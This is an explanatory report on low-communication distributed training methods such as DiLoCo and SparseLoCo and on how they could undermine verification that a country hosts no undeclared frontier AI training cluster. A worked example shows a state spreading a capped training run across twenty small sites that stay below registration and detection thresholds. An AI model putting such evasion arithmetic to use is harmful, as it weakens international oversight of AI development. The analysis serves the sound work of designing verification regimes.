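# Low-communication distributed training and the verification that a country hosts no undeclared AI training cluster

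## Why verifiers look for large sites

Absence verification means establishing that a prohibited activity or facility does not exist in a country. It is harder than checking a facility that the country has declared. In AI governance, the task arises when states agree to limit the training of the most capable ("frontier") models and one of them declares that no such training takes place on its territory. Most states would probably make that declaration. These low-capability states have few AI chips and no developer of frontier models. The other parties must judge whether each declaration, which may be a single line, is true.

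Verifiers usually look for large sites because training a frontier model has taken thousands of chips in one place, and a building that holds that many draws megawatts of power and needs heavy cooling equipment. Analysts can look for such a building, and if a country has none, it is probably not training a frontier model. Low-communication training, a family of methods in which separated groups of chips exchange far less data than usual, weakens that inference because many small buildings might do the work of one large one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, states that limits on training work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if whatever developers can train below the limit stays harmless.

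### Declared chips and undeclared ones

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's work into confirming that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could take place in a known data centre whose operator misreports what the chips did, in a hidden data centre, or on a large scattered collection of chips. When a low-capability state has declared nothing, nearly all the work is ruling out hidden data centres and scattered chips.

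Declared chips are much easier to check than undeclared ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early and detailed plan for verification by compute monitoring (Chinchilla is a language model). Software built into each chip saves, at random moments, a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory, which are the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The owner keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors draw a random sample of chips and ask the owner to show which run produced each fingerprint. Refusing inspection would itself be incriminating. A large run leaves fingerprints on many chips, so a modest sample is enough to detect it. For an owner of 100,000 chips, inspecting about 770 of them a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run of roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimated that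 about 230 inspectors could cover a world stock of ten million chips, slightly fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Inspectors need a list of chips to sample from. Shavit added a third component, monitoring of the chip supply chain, because an owner could otherwise amass chips in secret and understate the total. A state that declares no chips supplies no list, so inspectors don't know which buildings to visit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden capacity fails before the monitoring of chips already under control or the tracking of new ones. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors have more ordinary buildings to rule out.

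A search that finds nothing is evidence that no hidden site exists, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find one. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a hidden site exists, and d the chance that the search would find it if it does. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). In a hypothetical case where p is 10 per cent, a blank search leaves a chance of about 1 per cent if d is 90 per cent, but about 7 per cent if d is 30 per cent, which is only slightly lower than before the search. If the site is too small for the method to detect, d is close to zero and a blank search leaves the chance almost unchanged.

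No method removes all doubt, so somebody has to decide how much to accept. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow. Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. On Daley's account, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should live with, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty agreed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checking.

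### Compute, chips and fast links

The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The common yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that Shavit rates at 10^15 FLOP/s, and an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one such chip. At full speed, one H100 performs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

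Shavit used these figures to convert training runs into chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which ten H100s could deliver in a year. A projected model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 4,000 H100s for a year, and one with ten trillion weights would take about 412,000. The conversion assumes that every chip computes without pause, so it gives the minimum number of chips. Developers rarely want to wait a year, and finishing in three months takes four times as many chips.

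The thousands of chips in a large run had to sit together because they exchange so much data during training. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which lists how far to raise or lower each weight to reduce the model's errors. The developer's software applies these changes, and the next step starts from the new weights. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers split it across several, which must pass intermediate results to one another within every step. To speed up training, engineers also run several copies of the model, called replicas, at the same time, each on its own share of the data. In standard training, all replicas must average their gradients after every batch before any of them can continue, and for a large model that exchange can amount to hundreds of gigabytes.

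*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses a simple calculation to show how a slow link delays this procedure. Suppose that a batch takes 4 seconds to process. If the exchange takes 1 second within a cluster, a group of chips joined by very fast links, the chips are idle for a fifth of the time. If it takes 60 seconds over the public internet, they work for only 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25 per cent of the time. A run that would last 100 days in the cluster would then last about three and a half years. Anyone who wanted to train a large model within a useful time using standard methods therefore built a cluster and kept it in one building or on one campus. Methods that let replicas exchange data far less often remove much of this delay.

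The cluster's electricity demand made it conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a slightly higher figure per chip, about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes. In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs used well over 100 megawatts. Nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat, through cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls that is visible to satellites.

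### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The word "threshold" has several meanings in discussions of AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a proposal may state its compute threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP/s, and the two kinds of threshold work quite differently.

A cap on total training compute limits the number of operations used to train one model. That number grows over time, and nobody can determine it by looking at a data center from outside, because one that has run for a month looks the same as one that has run for a year.

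A registration threshold is the cluster size above which the owner must declare the chips and accept monitoring (16 H100s in the strictest draft that Koopmanschap and Barten list). It applies to the cluster's size at a given moment, whatever the chips are used for, so the owner of a large cluster that only runs models for users must still register it.

The detection floor is the size below which a search method cannot reliably find a site. For satellite images, Koopmanschap and Barten put it near 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on one analysis. The floor depends on the instruments and what the site looks like, not on treaty terms. Lowering the registration threshold would therefore make it illegal to hide more small sites without making them easier to find.

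The limit on training compute, the size at which a cluster must be registered, and the size at which analysts can reliably find it can all differ. In a hypothetical case, an agreement caps training at 10^26 FLOP and requires registration of any cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, while analysts can reliably find sites above 10,000. A state runs twenty sites of 900 H100-equivalents each, and the chips run at half their nominal speed.

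| Limit | Value | One site alone | Twenty sites on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | 10^26 FLOP | reached after about 7 years | reached after about 129 days |
| Registration threshold | 1,000 H100-equivalents per cluster | 900 | still 900 at each site |
| Detection floor | 10,000 H100-equivalents per site | 900 | still 900 at each site |

Twenty sites hold 18,000 chips, which at half speed perform 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 11 million seconds. If the state put all these chips in one hall, it would break the registration rule with a building of about 18 megawatts, well above the detection floor. Spreading the chips across twenty sites breaks only the cap, which is the limit that outsiders cannot observe directly.

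Dispersing the training would waste some of the computation. If the run needed 30 per cent more operations as a result, the state would take about 167 days to train a model as good as one a single cluster could produce at the cap. It would still exceed the cap on day 129, because the cap covers all operations, including wasted ones.

The example needs twenty sites because its cap is fairly high. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed prohibitions that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year takes at least 32,000 H100s, which would be hard to miss if they were all in one place. Reaching 10^24 takes 32, or 64 at half speed, and these could fit in one room. Under a cap that low, the absence of a large building doesn't show that there is no forbidden training, even if nobody trains across two sites.

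### Many sites, one owner

Kryś and colleagues write that policy writers often conflate different forms of dispersed training. They propose the term "distributed training" for runs that one central party coordinates across physically distant pools of chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Such companies do this mainly because no single location can supply enough power. In "decentralised training", as they define it, a community contributes the chips and no central party coordinates the run. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over ordinary internet connections with chips on different continents. They add that, as of 2025, no project had become fully decentralised, although some aimed to.

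A verifier trying to confirm that a country has no undeclared cluster should worry about a state that spreads one training run over many small sites of its own. By the definition of Kryś and colleagues this is distributed training, since one party is in charge, but the sites are as small as those of a decentralised project. Neither earlier example quite fits this concern, because the data centres behind GPT-4.5 belong to well-known companies and a project that asks strangers for computing time has trouble staying secret. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would discover an attempt to pool large amounts of consumer hardware.

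State ownership also takes away some of the verifier's sources. Kryś and colleagues discuss "compute structuring", in which a customer splits a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a piece. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports. Cloud companies could in principle catch such a customer by sharing information about data traffic. A government that uses its own buildings has no cloud company to report on it. It may also control the electricity utility whose records would show a steady load, and it can refuse overflights.

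Scher and Thiergart describe this threat most directly. Without dispersed training, they write, a verifier worried about runs on 100,000 H100s needs to find only sites of that size. With it, the same chips could be split among twenty data centres of 5,000 each. They add that a state determined to violate an agreement could afford the split even if it raised the cost by 30 per cent. That figure is an illustration rather than a measurement, and they call their understanding of the literature on dispersed training cursory. How serious the threat is depends heavily on whether the real increase is closer to 5 per cent or to 500.

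*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require controlling all distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. The paper itself accepts that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. But Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods change how a developer can arrange computing power without reducing the amount needed. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with." A large AI power would easily meet that condition, but a low-capability state would first have to obtain 100,000 H100s.

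## How training can work over slow connections

Spreading one training run over many small sites works only if the links between the sites can carry the data that the run exchanges. In standard training, that means a full gradient after every batch, with one number for every weight, or parameter, of the model. The time that one exchange takes is therefore

t = 2Pb / B

where P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bits per parameter, and B is the speed of the link in bits per second. The factor of 2 is there because the data must travel out and back.

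*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from the research institute Epoch AI, applies this arithmetic to a model like the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3. If each site has a link of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical household upload speed, and sends 32 bits per parameter, one exchange moves about 43 trillion bits and takes about 8 days. DeepSeek v3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 63 million, which takes about 235,000 updates. At 8 days per update, the training would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters.

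A government could use faster connections than households have. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that major internet providers mostly offer at least 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). At that speed one exchange would take 72 minutes, and all 235,000 would still take 32 years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to exchange data less often, send less each time, and keep the chips working while the data is in transit.

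### Exchanging less often

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic rule for applying a gradient g, changes the weights x to x − ηg, where η is a small step size. In local SGD, each site applies this rule for H steps without communicating with the others. All sites then replace their weights with the average across sites and repeat.

The sites can drift apart between exchanges, and the average of their weights may then be a poor model. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that the mean squared distance between the sites and their common average is at most 4η²G²H², where η is the step size, G bounds the size of the gradients and H is the number of steps between exchanges. Doubling H can therefore quadruple the drift, and smaller steps reduce it. Stich also proved that K sites still learn K times as fast as one, as long as H grows no faster than the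 square root of T/K, where T is the total number of steps. Under this rule, a run four times as long can leave twice as many steps between exchanges.

The proof covers only strongly convex problems, in which the error has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction from it, and training a neural network is not such a problem. Stich cites another analysis for non-convex problems, where H can grow only with the fourth root of T, so a run must be sixteen times as long for H to double. Both formulas leave out constants, so neither gives a usable value of H for a particular model, and the evidence for waiting hundreds of steps between exchanges comes from experiments.

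Much of that case began with Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a method from Google DeepMind that works as follows, starting from shared weights θ:

1. Each of k sites receives a copy of θ.
2. Site i trains its copy alone for H inner steps, on its own share of the data, and ends with weights θᵢ. The inner optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, is AdamW, which most developers of language models use.
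3. The site computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, which records how far each weight has moved.
4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and compute the average, Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/k.
5. Each site applies the outer optimiser. It updates a running total, m ← βm + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).
6. The next round starts from the new θ.

The running total m, called momentum, is a fading sum of earlier average changes. β (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly old changes fade, and α sets the size of the outer step. If β is 0 and α is 1, step 5 sets θ to the average of all the θᵢ, as in local SGD. With momentum, the weights move further when successive rounds change them in the same direction. When Douillard and colleagues compared outer optimisers, plain averaging performed poorly and the form of momentum used here, Nesterov momentum, performed best.

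A pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as in standard training. But a run of N inner steps needs N exchanges in standard training and N/H in DiLoCo, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. In the main experiment, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model each took 64,000 inner steps with H = 500, so they exchanged data 128 times. Douillard and colleagues chose 500 because more frequent exchanges improved the model only slightly.

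With H = 500, the DeepSeek-sized run needs 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and the total time they take falls from about 5,000 years to just under 11. Each exchange still takes 8 days, during which the chips are idle. The method also lowers model quality, and Epoch AI notes that the loss grows with the number of replicas.

### Sending less each time

Quantisation shrinks an exchange by using fewer bits for each number. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the exchange 4 times smaller, and going to 4 bits makes it 8 times smaller. Epoch AI puts the saving at two to four times, which fits a starting point of 16 bits. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, tested a 4-bit format with one sign bit and three exponent bits, which rounds each change to plus or minus a power of two. The receiving site adds the numbers at full 32-bit precision to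 keep the averaging stable. The team found no sign that this rounding made the model worse, even at a billion parameters.

Sparsification saves more by having each site send only some of its changes, usually the largest. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) introduces SparseLoCo, which combines sparsification with DiLoCo's rare exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports using SparseLoCo to train a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet. In that run, the software divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept the 64 largest in each block. For each of these it sent 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for the position in the block, since 12 bits can label 4,096 positions. One block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 1/146 of the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to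 send every number at 32 bits.

Most of those 896 bits encode positions rather than values. Each position takes 12 bits but in theory needs only 7.36, and reaching that limit would raise the saving to about 219 times. Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to the limit added too much overhead, so they kept the simple 12-bit labels.

A site that simply threw away 63 of every 64 changes would lose most of what it had learned. Error feedback prevents this. Each site keeps a buffer, eᵢ, of everything that it has not yet sent, and adds the buffer to its next pseudo-gradient before choosing what to send:

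sent = Q(Top-k(βeᵢ + Δᵢ))

eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ − sent

Here Top-k keeps the k largest numbers in each block, and Q rounds them to 2 bits. Suppose training calls for the same small change to a weight in every round. The weight's entry in the buffer grows until it ranks among the 64 largest in its block, and then the site sends it. Because β is 0.95, the buffer's old contents fade by 5 per cent a round, which limits the entry to twenty times the change from a single round. If that is still too small to rank among the 64 largest, the site never sends it.

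Sarfi and colleagues got poor results when they added sparsification to DiLoCo and kept its outer momentum, with or without error feedback. They found that the error-feedback buffer can replace momentum, since both are fading sums of past changes. SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum and applies the plain outer step θ ← θ − αΔ. For a model of 512 million parameters, standard training took 2,445 exchanges of about 1 gigabyte each, or roughly 2,500 gigabytes per replica. SparseLoCo took 15 inner steps between exchanges and sent about 3 per cent of the changes. It needed 163 exchanges of 17 megabytes each, or less than 3 gigabytes, and the model was nearly as good.

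These savings shrink as the number of sites grows. Every site picks different weights to send, so in Lidin and colleagues' system each site uploads one small file to cloud storage and downloads the files of all the others. Each site's download therefore grows with the number of sites, while its upload stays the same size.

### Computing while the data travels

In plain DiLoCo, the link is idle for H steps, and then the chips are idle while the whole model crosses the link. Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by dividing the model's layers, the successive stages through which data passes, into fragments of about three layers, each exchanged on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, the sites exchange the first fragment after steps 100 and 200 and the second after steps 150 and 250. The total amount of data stays the same, but the peak is lower. A 24-layer model in fragments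 of three layers needs an eighth of the peak bandwidth that plain DiLoCo does.

The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. The average arrives a few steps late, and by then each site's copy of the fragment has changed. The site applies the outer step to the last shared version and then blends the result with its current version, for example in equal parts. In 2025 experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that a delay of up to 10 steps worsened the model's error by less than 0.2 per cent. They advise a limit of 5 steps, because longer delays saved little more time.

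They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens with fragments, overlap, 4-bit numbers and H = 100. The replicas exchanged 1.1 terabytes, 400 times less than the 441 terabytes for standard training. They estimate that the run would take 0.88 hours on a 1 Gbps link, instead of 109. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, the method needed a link of between 1 and 5 Gbps to keep the chips busy 95 per cent of the time, while standard training needed 300 Gbps. The simulation covers only the links between data centres, not those inside them.

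Overlap helps less on very slow links, where 5 steps of computation take much less time than the exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports negligible gains from it at low bandwidth. In the same paper's tests of overlap without fragments on models of 1.5 billion parameters, training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The fragments therefore seem necessary for stability as well as for lowering the peak.

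How the required bandwidth changes with model size is less clear. In the simulation by Douillard and colleagues it stays roughly constant, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the exchange. Epoch AI assumes that a developer training a model n times as large will use about n² times as much computing power. Under that assumption, the time spent computing between exchanges falls by a factor of about n^0.7 while the data grows by a factor of n, so the link must be n^1.7 times as fast, or about fifty times for a model ten times as large. Epoch AI's assumption suits a company that can buy more chips. A state with a fixed stock of chips is closer to the simulation, since it would take longer to train a larger model.

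### The 5,000-year example again

The table below applies these savings to the DeepSeek-sized model on 60 Mbps links. The total for standard training is slightly over 5,000 years because the table does not round the time per exchange down to 8 days. Sparse updates replace the 4-bit numbers, so the two savings do not multiply.

| Method | Bits per parameter | Exchanges | Time per exchange | Total exchange time |
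|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32 | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 32 | 470 | 8.3 days | 10.7 years |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 4 | 470 | 25 hours | 16 months |
| Sparse updates, two sites | 0.22 | 470 | 1.4 hours | 27 days |
| Sparse updates, twenty sites | 0.22 | 470 | 13.6 hours | 266 days |

Suppose the computation takes 100 days and the model's 60 layers are divided into 20 fragments. If each fragment may spend up to 5 steps in transit, the link can carry data while the sites compute during 100 of every 500 steps. Streaming therefore lets at most 20 days of data exchange overlap with computation. The run would take about 107 days with two sites and about 346 days with twenty. With twenty sites, each would need a link of about 800 Mbps to avoid any delay.

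With 10 Gbps links, the state could train without most of these refinements. Using DiLoCo with H = 500 and full 32-bit numbers, exchanges would take about 23 days in total. Bandwidth is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a government that leases commercial lines than for volunteers on home connections.

These figures depend most on H, the number of inner steps between exchanges. None of these experiments combined 500 inner steps with such sparse updates on a model of this size, and Lidin and colleagues used only 30. With H = 30, the run needs about 17 times as many exchanges, which would take twenty sites 12 years on 60 Mbps links or 27 days on 10 Gbps links.

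The example also assumes that the model learns as much from each batch when training is dispersed. The twenty sites divide the original batch among them and take the same 235,000 steps as a single cluster. If they needed more steps to reach the same quality, both the computation and the exchanges would take longer. The example further assumes that the links run steadily at full speed and that the sites finish each round at about the same time. Epoch AI expects some of the techniques to fail at scale or in combination, but concludes that there are enough of them to keep bandwidth from limiting this kind of training anytime soon.

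### When one site cannot hold the model

DiLoCo requires every site to hold a full replica of the model. Douillard and colleagues count three 32-bit numbers per parameter in standard training, namely the weight and two that the AdamW optimiser keeps. DiLoCo adds two more for the outer step. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the first three numbers alone take up 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a site would need at least 100 of them, or about 170 to keep all five numbers on the chips. Streaming DiLoCo needs close to 100, because a site can keep most of the outer numbers in ordinary computer memory until it needs them.

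Smaller sites could share one replica through pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds a few consecutive layers. The first site runs a piece of the batch through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next site, which does the same. After the last layer, gradients travel back along the chain. To keep all the sites busy, the software feeds in many small pieces of the batch one after another. Some sites still wait at the beginning and end of each batch, while the pipeline fills and empties.

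In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this arrangement suits large models better than small ones. In their simplified version, each site multiplies two n × n matrices and sends the result on. The multiplication takes on the order of n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers. If n doubles, computation grows eightfold and traffic fourfold, so the link has twice as long to send each number. They call this the square-cube law.

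Their measurements agree with it. On 500 Mbps links, the chips were busy 18 per cent of the time for a small language model and 82 per cent for one with layers as wide as GPT-3's. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly that between continents, the figure for the larger model fell to 60 per cent. They used Nvidia V100s, which are much slower than H100s. A faster chip finishes its share sooner, so it spends more of its time waiting for the link. In another test, which used 8-bit activations and reused the same weights across layers, a pipeline of T4 chips reached 92 per cent of its best possible speed, while one of faster A100s reached 66 per cent.

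Pipeline traffic also grows with the number of tokens, and nothing like inner steps can reduce it, because a site cannot start work until activations arrive. In a model as wide as GPT-3, each token's activations are 12,288 numbers. At 16 bits per number, sending activations forward and gradients back for 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3,100 years over a single 60 Mbps link. Several pipelines can share the work, but splitting a model between sites needs far more bandwidth than giving each site a full replica.

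Activations are also harder to compress than gradients. According to *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), gradients contain a lot of redundancy and activations do not. Errors from compressed activations also build up from layer to layer. The paper's solution is to change the model so that its activations become compressible. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token is represented by d numbers, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The paper restricts certain weights so that everything the layers add lies in the same small subspace and can be described with k numbers, where k is much smaller than d.

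The starting values, which encode the token and its position, do not fit in that subspace. Every site therefore stores a fixed table of them at the outset. If X stands for the activations, F for the values from the table and U for a d × k matrix that defines the subspace, a site sends

C = (X − F)U

and the next site recovers X = CUᵀ + F. Nothing is lost in the recovery, because X − F lies entirely in the subspace. With d = 4,096, a hundredfold saving means sending about 41 numbers per token. Ramasinghe and colleagues report savings of up to 100 times on links as slow as 80 Mbps, using low-end chips. They also split a model of 8 billion parameters across four regions and found that it learned as well as it would have over data-centre links.

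Even with that saving, the GPT-3-wide example would need about 6.7 Gbps between neighbouring sites, summed over all its pipelines, to finish in 100 days. A state could limit the number of such links by grouping its sites. Each group of a few nearby, well-connected sites would hold one replica as a pipeline, and the groups would exchange pseudo-gradients as in DiLoCo.

### Reinforcement learning

The methods described so far apply to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model attempts each of a large number of problems many times, and an automatic checker scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and the machines that do this do not need to exchange gradients.

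Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this property in *INTELLECT-2* to train a 32-billion-parameter model with chips scattered around the world. A central group of training machines sends the current weights to relay servers, and the scattered machines download them from there. Those machines generate solutions and send back the text with some data for checking it. A 10,000-token solution is only tens of kilobytes, whereas a 32-bit gradient for the model would be 128 gigabytes.

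The weights are the only large item sent, and they travel in one direction. At 16 bits per parameter they come to 64 gigabytes, which a 60 Mbps link can download in about 2.4 hours. In a synchronous design, the scattered machines would have to wait for each new version. In the asynchronous design, they keep writing solutions with the old weights while the new ones arrive. Epoch AI says the weights in use are often 2 to 5 updates old. Training can tolerate only somewhat old weights, and Jaghouar and colleagues' system generally rejects solutions from outdated versions of the model.

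A machine that only writes solutions also needs less memory. It has to hold the weights but not the optimiser's numbers, so the same model takes up 64 gigabytes instead of 384. Some of the scattered machines can therefore be consumer-grade.

Asynchronous reinforcement learning still needs a cluster. It starts from an already pretrained model, which for INTELLECT-2 was the openly available QwQ-32B, and the machines that update the weights still sit together with fast links between them. According to Epoch AI, the scattered machines in INTELLECT-2 used four times as much computing power as the training machines, which leaves about a fifth of the total in one place.

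## What controlled experiments show about the cost of dispersal

The estimates of exchange time assumed that a dispersed run learns as much from each batch as a single cluster does. Researchers test this assumption by training the same model twice with the same amount of data and compute, once by the standard method and once with separated replicas. Any difference in quality then comes from the method.

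Quality here usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Some papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Small differences matter, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of many sizes on 20 tokens per parameter and found that the loss of standard training follows

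L ≈ 18.13 × N^−0.0953

where N is the number of parameters. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, and therefore to N². Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.2 per cent, and making up for a loss that is 1 per cent too high takes about 23 per cent more compute. A dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP with that handicap has a local-equivalent compute (what a single cluster would need to match it) of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

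### More replicas, higher loss

The first DiLoCo results suggested that dispersed training might do about as well as standard training with the same compute. The main run of 2023 by Douillard and colleagues, with 8 replicas and 500 inner steps, started from a partly trained model of 150 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 15.02. With the same compute, standard training reached 15.30 when the batch was eight times as large, and 14.72 when it kept the original batch and took eight times as many steps. DiLoCo's loss was less than 1 per cent better than that of the large-batch run and less than 1 per cent worse than that of the longer run. The large-batch run was probably the weaker baseline, since Charles and colleagues later found that the results of standard training deteriorate quickly as the batch grows, while DiLoCo's hardly do.

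The same paper includes runs with up to 64 replicas. Each replica took a fixed number of steps, so total compute grew with the number of replicas. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues fixed the total amount of data instead. They used 30 inner steps and tuned the batch size and both step sizes separately for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the results to predict these settings for the two largest models. The table gives the difference in loss from standard training for some of their models. They did not train the two largest with 8 replicas.

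| Parameters | Loss, standard training | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

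DiLoCo with one replica is ordinary, undispersed training with an extra momentum step every 30 steps. It beat standard training at every model size tested, so some of DiLoCo's good results come from a better optimiser, which a single cluster could also use. At each model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, the loss rose with each doubling of replicas.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the rise to the small share of each batch that a replica receives. AdamW, the usual inner optimiser, rescales every gradient using running estimates of its recent size and direction, and a small batch makes those estimates noisy. In standard training, the replicas average their gradients before AdamW rescales them, so much of the noise cancels out. In DiLoCo, each replica rescales its own gradients, and the replicas average the resulting updates later. Suppose an optimiser kept only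 the sign of each gradient, and two replicas computed +3 and −1 for the same weight. Averaging first gives +1, so the weight moves. Taking the signs first gives +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the weight does not move.

A larger total batch helps only partly. In Charles and colleagues' fits, the best total batch size grows with the number of replicas to the power 0.34, so going from 1 to 8 replicas roughly doubles it but still leaves each replica with about a quarter of the single-replica batch.

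Sarfi and colleagues found much larger penalties when they tested SparseLoCo, which sends only a small fraction of the changes. With 8 replicas, 15 inner steps and a model of 512 million parameters, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.70, against 2.69 for standard training and 2.76 for DiLoCo. The gap widened when they raised the number of inner steps to 50 and added replicas. The table shows SparseLoCo at whichever density (the share of changes sent) worked best. It converts loss into compute using the losses that standard training reached at 512 million and 2 billion parameters in the same paper.

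| Replicas | DiLoCo loss | SparseLoCo loss | Compute relative to a single cluster, DiLoCo | Compute relative to a single cluster, SparseLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 16 | 2.87 | 2.80 | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 32 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 5.3 times | 3.8 times |

These conversions are rough, but at nearly the same model size, 8 DiLoCo replicas raised the loss much more for Sarfi and colleagues (4.5 per cent) than for Charles and colleagues (1.7 per cent). One likely reason is that Sarfi and colleagues used a very large batch, about 4.2 million tokens, so the whole run had only 2,445 steps. The replicas synchronised every 50 steps, so they did so only 49 times.

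The best densities in that test were between 6 and 25 per cent. At 1.56 per cent, the density that gave the smallest exchange times in the previous section, the loss with 32 replicas was 3.00, which corresponds to about eight times the compute of a single cluster. A state with slow links may therefore have to choose between sending more data and wasting more computation.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test so far in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, training a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas at equal compute. They kept the total batch at about 524,000 tokens, so with 128 replicas each one processed only two 2,048-token passages per step. DiLoCo performed worse as the number of replicas grew. Their own method, IsoLoCo, splits each layer's combined update into independent directions and gives them all equal strength, so that a few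 strong directions do not dominate. IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo by a margin that widened with the number of replicas, and it narrowed the gap to standard training but did not close it.

Horoi and colleagues also tested MuLoCo, a 2025 variant of DiLoCo that replaces the AdamW optimiser with Muon. Muon evens out the directions of each update inside every replica, before any averaging. Combining Muon with IsoLoCo gave the lowest loss of all the low-communication methods with 32 or more replicas. IsoLoCo with AdamW matched or beat MuLoCo when there were many replicas. These results suggest that better methods could still considerably reduce the penalty for dispersing training, so a verifier who relied on DiLoCo's 2023 design would overestimate it.

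There are fewer independent confirmations than papers. Douillard is an author of all three Google studies, and Thérien and Belilovsky worked on both SparseLoCo and IsoLoCo. Still, different teams using different data all find that quality falls as the number of replicas increases.

### Larger models, smaller penalty

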